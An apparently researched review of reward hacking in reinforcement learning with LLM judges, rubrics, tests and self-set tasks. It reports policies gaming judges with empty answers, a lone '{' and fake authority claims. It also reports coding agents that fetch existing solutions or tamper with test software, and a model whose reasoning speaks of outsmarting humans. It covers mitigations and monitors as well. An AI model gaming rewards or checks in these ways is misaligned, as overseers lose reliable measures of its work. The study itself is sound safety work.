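The claim of authority reads "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." In the false explanation, the policy writes that certain theorems prove the answer correct, but gives no answer. The claim of authority earns the most rewards, although the policy writes the fake notice most often and the judge accepts the false explanation most often.

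### Planting the patterns and predicting the winner

To test the prediction, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on problems whose answers are whole numbers. They studied 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. Before training, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses matched any of these patterns. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the exposure would be below 0.03.

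They therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, with a different share in each of three starting policies. They then measured how often each starting policy produced each pattern and how often each judge accepted it.

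The core experiments used four judges: Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge; the model it was fine-tuned from; Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct; and xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Three more were used to test whether the findings held for other judges. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight attempts at each of 32 problems per step, and the judge's verdict was the only reward.

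Every ten steps, the researchers measured what share of the policy's outputs followed each pattern, were wrong, and still won the judge's approval. They counted a pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive measurements. The 36 main runs gave these results:

| Judges | Problems | Runs | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four core judges | hard | 12 | 7 |
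| Four core judges | easy | 12 | 0 |
| Three new judges | hard | 9 | 5 |
| One core judge, nothing planted | hard | 3 | 0 |

In all 12 runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

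False-positive rates are still good predictors of which patterns a model will exploit. In the core runs, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one about 94% of the time, and higher exposure 97% of the time. Exposure has a clearer advantage in predicting which pattern the model will exploit first.

Exposure also helps to explain Huang and colleagues' result. Their fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge, and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs, but exploited the original only in the run where a pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92. No pattern below that level spread in any of the main runs.

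The judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 85% of problems and almost none of the other patterns. The more recent Qwen3.8-27B accepted hardly any of the patterns. Lyu and colleagues did not train against it because even the most favourable starting policy would have earned too few rewards.

In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far more than a developer would expect to find in real data. Six further runs used only two patterns each, at 3–3.8% of the examples in total. The researchers chose pairs in which exposure predicted a different winner from one of its two factors alone, and they recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair:

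| Judge | Exploited first (share of responses × judge accepts) | Other planted pattern | Predicted step | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority (2.1% × 61%) | False explanation (0.6% × 90%) | 82 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone "{" (2.5% × 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.7% × 86%) | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | False explanation (1.4% × 90%) | Fake system notice (1.9% × 30%) | 84 | 60 |

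Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs. The predicted steps come from a line fitted to the main runs. On that line, doubling the exposure roughly halves the time until exploitation begins. Each actual step fell within the recorded range, but all six came earlier than the central prediction, so the predictions of timing are less reliable than those of order.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

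Before the experiment, the policy had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts and each easy problem in five to seven. Both sets used the same planted patterns and the same judges, which accepted the patterns equally often on each set. Yet no run on easy problems led to exploitation.

In a group of eight, if the judge accepts a share q of the attempts, GRPO gives each accepted attempt

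advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The 7 is there because this implementation divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance, which makes the advantages about 6% smaller.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a hard problem and the judge accepts only one, the worthless answer "{". Then the accepted share is q = 1/8, and that answer's advantage is √6.125, or about 2.47. On an easy problem, the judge might accept "{" along with five correct attempts. Then q = 3/4, and the advantage is √(1.75/6), or about 0.54. The same worthless answer gets 4.6 times as much reinforcement on the hard problem.

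These are single groups. Early in the actual runs, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19–23% of all responses on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. At these average rates, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

A second reason, which may matter more, is that a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. The claim of authority, which the judge accepts 61% of the time, does far better than the average response on hard problems. On easy problems it does no better than the policy's honest attempts, so its rewards and penalties roughly cancel out. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that accounts for the policy's overall acceptance rate. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did, mainly because it ranked patterns on easy problems lower.

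The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the hard and easy problems came from different mixes of two datasets, but the result fits the arithmetic.

### How a second pattern takes over

In six of the runs, a second pattern later became common. It always had a higher false-positive rate than the first, because GRPO scores each answer against others in its group.

At the start, the judge accepts about 21% of the policy's responses to hard problems. It accepts claims of authority 61% of the time and false explanations 90% of the time. Both rates are far above the average, so both patterns can spread. Claims of authority are more frequent, so they collect more rewards and spread first. Once they fill most groups, the average acceptance rate approaches 61%. A claim of authority then has no advantage over the average response, while a false explanation is still accepted 29 percentage points more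 often. False explanations therefore spread until they replace claims of authority.

A second pattern can follow the first only if the policy still produces it. In one run with these two patterns, claims of authority rose sharply at step 50 and false explanations at step 70. In the other run, false explanations disappeared before they could spread, and claims of authority stayed dominant. With "{" and "Thought process:", the second pattern rose 10 steps after the first in one run and 130 steps after it in the other.

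Initial exposure to grading errors predicts which one the model exploits first, but not which ones it exploits later, because the frequency of different patterns in the model's answers and the judge's average acceptance rate both change during training. To anticipate a switch from one exploit to another, a developer would have to keep measuring both and watch especially for rare patterns that the judge almost always accepts.

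### Small models and artificial habits

These experiments cover one small policy, short runs and problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation came from only three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. The researchers also knew all 14 patterns in advance. A developer can calculate exposure only for patterns already identified, and a stronger policy may discover others.

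The biggest difference between the experiments and ordinary training is that patterns were planted in the policy beforehand. The three main runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. In another run without them, against Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, the policy used a pattern in only five of 76,800 attempts. The experiments therefore show which of several existing patterns training will strengthen, but not how a policy acquires them.

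Models can also learn exploits that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues' larger policy arrived at "{" and gibberish without planting, in longer runs with 8,192 responses per batch instead of 256. More responses give a rare pattern more chances to appear, although each one also counts for less in the average. The absence of exploitation in 300 small steps is therefore weak evidence that a large training run would avoid it. The 1.92 threshold may also depend on run length. If the fitted line holds for weaker patterns, one with an exposure of 0.5 would take off at about step 570, long after these runs ended.

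### Blocking a pattern or replacing the judge

The simplest remedy is to add a rule that rejects a known pattern. Lyu and colleagues tried this in four runs, again recording their predictions beforehand. In two, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited. The policy exploited a different one instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later.

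Exposure correctly predicted which grading error the model would learn to exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted none. In the fourth run, exposure predicted the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge already accepted 26% of the policy's outputs overall, so adding the notice gave almost no advantage, and the model learned to use the claim of authority instead.

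Accepting only whole-number answers would have blocked all 14 patterns. But a program can grade whole-number answers without an LLM judge, and for problems that need a judge, it is much harder to write a rule that excludes every empty answer.

Better judges offer more protection. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 negative examples, each containing only the first sentence of a model's solution, which typically states a plan without carrying it out. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted the ten empty answers 0.1% of the time on average, though none of them appeared among the added examples. Its agreement with human graders was as high as GPT-4o's. A judge trained on the 160,000 examples alone accepted the empty answers 1.1% of the time, and the model that both judges started from accepted them 12.6% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore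 came from training on ordinary grading examples, perhaps helped by a different prompt.

This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' results, in which the fine-tuned judge was the one that failed. One difference is that their judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, whereas Zhao and colleagues' judge answered only yes or no. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning creates more opportunities for a misleading answer to affect the verdict. The xVerify judges also give only a verdict, and they were the most robust in both studies that tested them. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with one of these judges, the judge's scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation in any of their six xVerify runs.

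Leaving out the reasoning isn't enough to make a judge robust, though. Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of the empty answers even though it answered only yes or no. The robust judges gave short outputs and had also been trained specifically to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Gradient regularization and the KL penalty

Another approach keeps the faulty judge and changes how the policy learns from it. The usual method is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from the starting model's. The penalty makes strange outputs such as endless brackets less likely, but it also limits how much the policy can learn.

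Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose an alternative. The gradient shows how quickly the average reward changes as each of the policy's weights changes, and its norm is a measure of the overall steepness. Their method maximises

average reward − γ × (norm of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that small changes in a response, such as different brackets, usually don't affect whether it is correct. If they cause a large change in the judge's score, the judge is probably wrong about one of the versions. Exploits should therefore often lie on narrow peaks, where a slight change in the policy loses much of the reward. Penalising steepness steers the policy towards broader peaks, where the judge should be more accurate.

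To estimate the penalty's effect, the method computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly in that direction, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. In one experiment, this increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

Ackermann and colleagues trained two small policies on GSM8K, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the correct answer and gave scores from 1 to 5. For comparison, they also trained with a rule-based reward. These are the policies' true accuracies on test problems:

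| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No safeguard | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| LLM judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

When trained with the judge and no safeguard, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues saw excessive brackets and invented HTML tags in the outputs of policies that exploited the judge. Gradient regularization prevented most of the damage and worked clearly better than the KL penalty. But the rule-based reward with no safeguard gave better results than the judge with gradient regularization at both policy sizes.

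A rising gradient norm might also be a warning sign of exploitation, since the norm rose as exploitation began in the run without a safeguard. A developer could monitor it even where no program can check the true accuracy.

The theory behind the method assumes that actions vary smoothly, which is not true of text, and that exploits lie on narrow peaks in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge gives high scores to a broad range of wrong answers, their method could favour exploitation and the gradient norm could give false reassurance. They did not see this in their experiments. But Llama 3 70B accepted a blank space, a full stop and the word "Solution" on 70–95% of problems, which looks more like the broad pattern than a narrow peak.

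## Rubrics: grading work that no program can check

In maths training, a judge can compare each answer with a known one, but a research report, a design or a readable piece of code has no single right answer. Two good reports on the same subject may have almost no sentences in common, and a well-organised report may be wrong. Developers often have a judge model score such work against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Either a formula or the judge itself then combines the verdicts into one number.

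### From general principles to a rubric for each task

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) traces this approach to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In that method, a model judges which answers better fit a fixed set of written principles, and training favours those answers. The same principles apply to every request, so they help little in deciding whether a report on network failures covers the right failures. Newer methods therefore use a separate rubric for each task.

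The table below adapts a rubric for such a report from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). The weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gave them to four similar classes of criteria. The two reports are invented. Report A includes everything but gives a wrong explanation of how DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, breaks down. Report B is correct but leaves out the optional extras and assumes readers know the technical terms.

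| Class | Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Identifies several common types of failure | 1.0 | met | met |
| Key | Analyses each one | 1.0 | met | met |
| Key | Has a clear structure | 1.0 | met | met |
| Important | Explains typical symptoms | 0.7 | met | met |
| Important | Gives concrete, practical advice | 0.7 | met | met |
| Important | Makes technical concepts clear | 0.7 | met | not met |
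| Important | Keeps a professional, objective tone | 0.7 | met | met |
| Optional | Sorts failures into categories | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Optional | Suggests preventive measures | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Optional | Uses concrete scenarios | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Error | Avoids wrong technical explanations | 0.9 | not met | met |
| Error | Avoids bare lists of failure names | 0.9 | met | met |
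| Error | Avoids unrelated content | 0.9 | met | met |

The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria:

- Report A: 8.5 / 9.4 = 0.90
- Report B: 7.8 / 9.4 = 0.83

If both reports were in the same group of attempts, GRPO would favour Report A, even though its explanation is wrong. Report A loses only 0.9 out of 9.4 for the mistake, however serious it is, and gains 1.6 for its extras.

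### What rubric rewards gained

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both working from a reference answer to each question. Each rubric had 7–20 criteria. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, used the rubrics to grade the trained model's answers.

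For comparison, the team trained the same model with a judge that simply scored each answer from 1 to 10. In the best rubric method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. This method beat the simple scoring by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It also worked better than the weighted sum shown above, whose fixed weights are hard to tune. Using one list of generic criteria for all questions did worse than using a separate rubric for each.

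A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
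| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics were about as good as human ones if the model had a reference answer. Rubrics written without one did only 0.3 points better than a judge that compared answers directly with a reference. Gunjal and colleagues describe even this weakest rubric method as significantly better, but the table doesn't support that claim.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in the main comparison, so the trained model may partly have learned what that judge accepts. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but easier to trust, because those questions have fixed answers.

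Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had its model Kimi K2 (2025) grade its own work using rubrics. Moonshot's staff supplied the rubrics, some general and some for particular kinds of request, and the model, acting as the critic, compared its answers in pairs. The critic also kept training on tasks whose results a program could verify, which gave its grading an outside check. Kimi K2's published benchmark scores reflect all of its training, so they don't isolate the effect of the self-critique.

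### Partial credit for unfinished work

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, examined whether GPT-4o-mini is reliable enough for this job. They compared its verdicts with those of a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked 10.3% of all criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science as met.

They then trained a policy against it. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly judged the policy to satisfy were rejected by the whole panel. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

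The difference also appeared on HealthBench. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.6% and was still improving when training ended.

The wrongly accepted criteria fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, the answer did only part of what the criterion required. A report might give a failure's symptoms when the criterion asks for symptoms and causes.
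- In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer never stated.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore makes fewer mistakes but of the same kinds, so it is also worth changing how people and models write criteria. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice unstated problems in office work, says that each criterion should test one thing and give credit for proposing a way to reduce a risk, since predicting the risk is easier. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, labels each of its 101 rubric items as coverage or quality, so that mentioning a subject doesn't earn the credit for treating it well.

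Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrowed as the policy learned to follow the rubric without being shown it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. GPT-4o-mini's scores gave no such warning, since they were still at or near their highest when training ended.

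### An accurate judge with an incomplete rubric

Even when the judge applies a rubric correctly, training against it can make answers worse. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when not given it.

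On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual accuracy, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. These criteria carried about 90% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried under 9%. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

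This evidence is correlational, and the panel's preferences without a rubric aren't ground truth. But LLM judges are often biased towards long answers, so the panel's preference for shorter ones is hard to dismiss. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also put most of their weight (76%) on content that should be present. A higher HealthBench score, including the one in *Rubrics as Rewards*, may therefore partly reflect answers that are more complete but less accurate.

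A rubric can also turn a doubtful claim into a requirement. Suppose the reference answer states, without evidence, that faulty cables cause most network failures, and the model writing the rubric makes this a criterion. The judge then checks only whether a report repeats the claim, so a report that correctly disputes it loses credit. The rubric-writing prompt in *MetaRubric* (2026) forbids unsupported facts and requires each criterion to list the source facts behind it. This stops the model from inventing facts, but it doesn't help if the source is wrong.

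Another remedy, proposed in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy doesn't keep optimising the same list. This may make the list harder to game, but it can't add a missing penalty. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training starts.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore added one known bias at a time. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second checked only for a chosen feature and added 0.5 to the reward when it was present. The features were certain words, phrases of good wishes, praise for the answer itself, and a particular format.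 Because the researchers recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the bonus began to rise without any gain in quality.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on two datasets, one for following instructions (VerInstruct) and one for medical questions (HealthBench). The policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs:

| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
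|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and in poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. On both datasets, the lower the ratio, the later exploitation began. This makes sense under GRPO, because if self-praise tends to appear in bad answers, their low rubric scores offset some of the bonus. Wang and colleagues conclude that policies find a bias sooner when the feature it rewards is associated with good work. But none of the ratios is far above 1, so the runs mainly show that an association with bad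 work delays exploitation.

The researchers suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the policy produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it. That fits the exposure measure of Lyu and colleagues, since a judge can reward a pattern only after it appears.

Once exploitation began, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps, except in the run with the format bias. When instructed to use that format, the model managed it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Doubling the bonus didn't noticeably speed up the spread of the format.

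Self-praise took the longest to emerge but lowered performance the most. The model scored 42.8% on HealthBench before training and 47.4% after training with an unaltered judge. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1%. With the other two biases, it scored 43–44%, a much smaller gain than with the unaltered judge.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. The agent is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its best version compares early answers with late ones. It came within 16 steps of the true start in five runs and was 82 steps late in the run with the format bias. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

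### Code that passes its tests

Programmers have tests, but tests cover only part of what people want from code. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's language models, compares the main kinds of grader by three properties:

| Grader | Cheap at large scale | Reflects what the user wants | Resists exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | yes | only partly | fairly well |
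| LLM judge | yes | yes | no |
| Human experts | no | yes | yes |

The middle "yes" for LLM judges is generous, given how far a rubric can lead even strong judges away from their own overall preferences.

Tests can match the task poorly. Among tasks built from real code changes, the team found instructions that relied on private chat messages and a test that required a spelling mistake in the output. An agent inspected each task's repository, instruction and tests, and the team removed the tasks it found unclear or mismatched. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two of three coding benchmarks and about the same on the third.

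Even a suitable test checks only the final code, not how the agent produced it. Although the team had removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it, the agent still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts. Of those attempts, 72.3% passed, compared with 60.0% overall. The agent tried to tamper with the testing software in a larger share of attempts, but those passed less often than average.

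The team then added a monitor that reads each attempt's commands, network requests and edits, and lowers the reward for suspicious ones. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looks for new tricks to add to the monitor's list. These are average results on three versions of SWE-bench, with the last row added up from the other two:

| | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
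| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. The improvement is large, but the same monitor was used to train the agent and to determine which passes were clean. If an agent had learned a trick missing from the list, this table would still count its passes as clean.

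The Qwen team used rubrics with about 26 items per task to grade web pages, where appearance and behaviour matter. A judge that saw the source code and screenshots ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. Guessing between two options should be right half the time, so ties may explain some of the disagreement. Averaging over hundreds of tasks hides such errors when models are ranked, but GRPO learns from comparisons between attempts at a single task.

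Policies trained with judges of this kind wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. In the team's alternative, a model plans a list of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a browser carries them out on the page, and a judge scores the recorded result against the rubric. Policies trained with this judge scored higher on test tasks, and their code stayed about the same length.

The team also used the judge to choose the best of four attempts as training examples for an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus. The model's score in a human evaluation of web development rose from 78 to 84. This is the most convincing gain from a rubric here, because people did the final grading. But the comparison was with the model before the extra training, so some of the gain may come from the training itself rather than from the judge.

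Users can supply feedback too. The team collected more than 125,000 conversations between engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a model label each of the engineers' replies. After the opening request, 20.0% of the replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because satisfied users mostly move on to the next request. Training on these labels raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. But users can object only to faults they notice, so the labels may miss hidden bugs.

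### Finer scores and graders chosen for each query

A judge that gives whole-number scores often rates two attempts the same. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li et al., 2026) found ties in 27% of comparisons between attempts at command-line tasks. Its method averages all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. Suppose the judge gives two attempts a 60% chance of a 15 each, with the other 40% on a 16 for the first and a 14 for the second. Ordinary scoring would give both a 15, but their averages are 15.4 and 14.6.

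With a 20-level scale, the judge picked the successful attempt over a failed one 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1% with the coarsest scale. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Averaging the scores on three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75–76% for any one criterion alone.

The judge may also favour whichever attempt it reads first. To choose among many attempts, the method arranges them in a random ring and has the judge compare each pair of neighbours, so each attempt is read first once and second once. This cancels the preference on average.

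As a training reward, the method helped only modestly in maths, where GRPO needed about 10% less data to reach the same result. Finer scores also carry a risk under GRPO. As with Agent World Model's partial credit, an attempt that scores only slightly higher than the others can receive the same advantage as one that is the only success. If the higher score comes from a bias, such as one towards longer answers, training will reinforce that bias just as strongly.

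*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent pick a suitable grader for each query from a growing library. If the library has none, the agent writes a checking program or downloads a specialised reward model from Hugging Face. Before adding a new program, the system reviews the code and runs it. For a downloaded model, it checks that the tool's description matches the original documentation. These checks are less demanding than the Tencent team's probes, which use attempts known to be right or wrong.

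The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths, coding, translation and conversation together:

| Grader in training | School maths (GSM8K) | Conversation | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.5 | 69.0 | 37.8 |
| One general reward model | 11.3 | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 72.0 | 71.3 | 39.9 |
| Graders that people chose for each subject | 42.4 | 63.9 | 33.6 |
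| RLAR | 73.6 | 67.0 | 41.7 |

RLAR had the best average. With the single reward model, the policy's GSM8K score collapsed, but its score on MATH, a harder set of problems, fell only from 49.8 to 47.6. Training with the human-chosen graders lowered both scores, even though those graders included an exact check of maths answers, so something other than grader quality must have affected these runs.

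RLAR left the model slightly worse at conversation, the only subject here that neither a program nor a reference text can grade, than it was before training. Training with GPT-5 as the judge worked better, but GPT-5 also graded the conversation test, and the resulting model wrote answers about a third longer.

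## Models that set and mark their own tasks

In Agent World Model, GPT-5 wrote the tasks and much smaller models practised on them. Other developers have the model being trained set the tasks, grade the attempts, or both. These systems differ in how much of the score comes from outside that model. A program that runs an answer can show that it is wrong even if the model would have graded it as correct.

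### Absolute Zero: puzzles with computed answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input. The system runs the program to find the output, which gives a puzzle with a known answer. As the solver, the model then attempts the puzzle. There are three types:

- Predict the output from the program and the input.
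- Find an input that makes the program produce a given output. Any input that works counts as correct.
- Write a program from a short description and half of a set of input–output pairs. The checker also tries it on the half that the solver hasn't seen.

The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different results on two runs. The proposer's prompt includes several earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different. Training began with one program that returns its input unchanged, and used no human-written problems.

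The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

proposer's reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds

If the solver gets 2 of 8 attempts right, the proposer receives 0.75. One success in eight earns 0.875 but no success earns nothing, so a proposer that aims for the hardest solvable puzzles will often get zero. If the solver's true pass rate is p, the average reward over many groups of eight attempts is

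expected reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

| Solver's true pass rate | Proposer's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The reward peaks at a pass rate of about 26%. It measures difficulty rather than usefulness, so a needlessly convoluted program gets the same reward as an instructive one with the same pass rate.

The table below gives average scores on coding and maths tests, with the best result from other researchers who trained the same starting model on curated problems:

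| Starting model | Before training | Best with curated problems | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their best model, the Coder version, beat the previous best of its kind by 1.8 points. But the earlier model was trained from the general Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points below it when trained from the same base. Self-made puzzles were therefore competitive with curated problems, but not clearly better. More surprisingly, the Coder model's maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its practice involved code.

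Rewarding the proposer contributed little. The general model scored 46.8 with the full method and 45.4 when the researchers trained only the solver and prompted the proposer without training it. Hiding the earlier puzzles from the proposer lowered the score to 43.8, and using only the first type of puzzle lowered it to 43.3. Variety evidently mattered more than finely tuned difficulty. Larger Coder models gained more than smaller ones. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, the 7-billion model 10.2 and the 14-billion model 13.2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from curated problems.

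That Llama model also produced some alarming reasoning, writing in one puzzle that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. They don't establish whether the training caused this reasoning. The checker scored only the final answer, so the reward didn't discourage such text.

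### Self-Challenging agents: testing the verifier too

Absolute Zero checks the answer to every puzzle by running Python, but a request to exchange an item in a shop needs its own verifier. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Meta in which the model first explores the environment with its tools, then writes an instruction, a verifier, an example solution and three examples of failure. The system keeps the task only if the verifier accepts the solution and rejects all three failures.

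The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is small for this job. In the shop environment, 47.7% of its tasks had a verifier that ran, 9.5% had a solution that passed, and 5.2% met every condition.

One of the researchers then inspected 50 attempts at tasks from each stage of filtering. Keeping only tasks whose example solution passed the verifier removed many impossible tasks but increased the number of false positives, because a lenient verifier accepts even a bad solution. Suppose 20 of 1,000 verifiers accept anything, the other 980 are sound, and 10% of the example solutions are right. The filter keeps all 20 lenient verifiers and 98 sound ones, so the lenient share rises from 2% to 17%.

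Adding the failure examples eliminated false positives from the sample, but with only 50 attempts, the true share could still be several per cent. Many false negatives remained. One task was to return "one of my latest orders", but the instruction didn't specify which, so an agent could follow it and still fail.

The model then trained on its own successful attempts at 800 of these tasks. The version that wrote the tasks stayed fixed and received no reward. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues used an earlier method called PAE (Proposer-Agent-Evaluator), in which the same model writes tasks without exploring first and then judges the attempts itself. These are the success rates on existing benchmark tasks:

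| Environment | Before training | PAE, judged by the model | Self-Challenging, checked by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Shop | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

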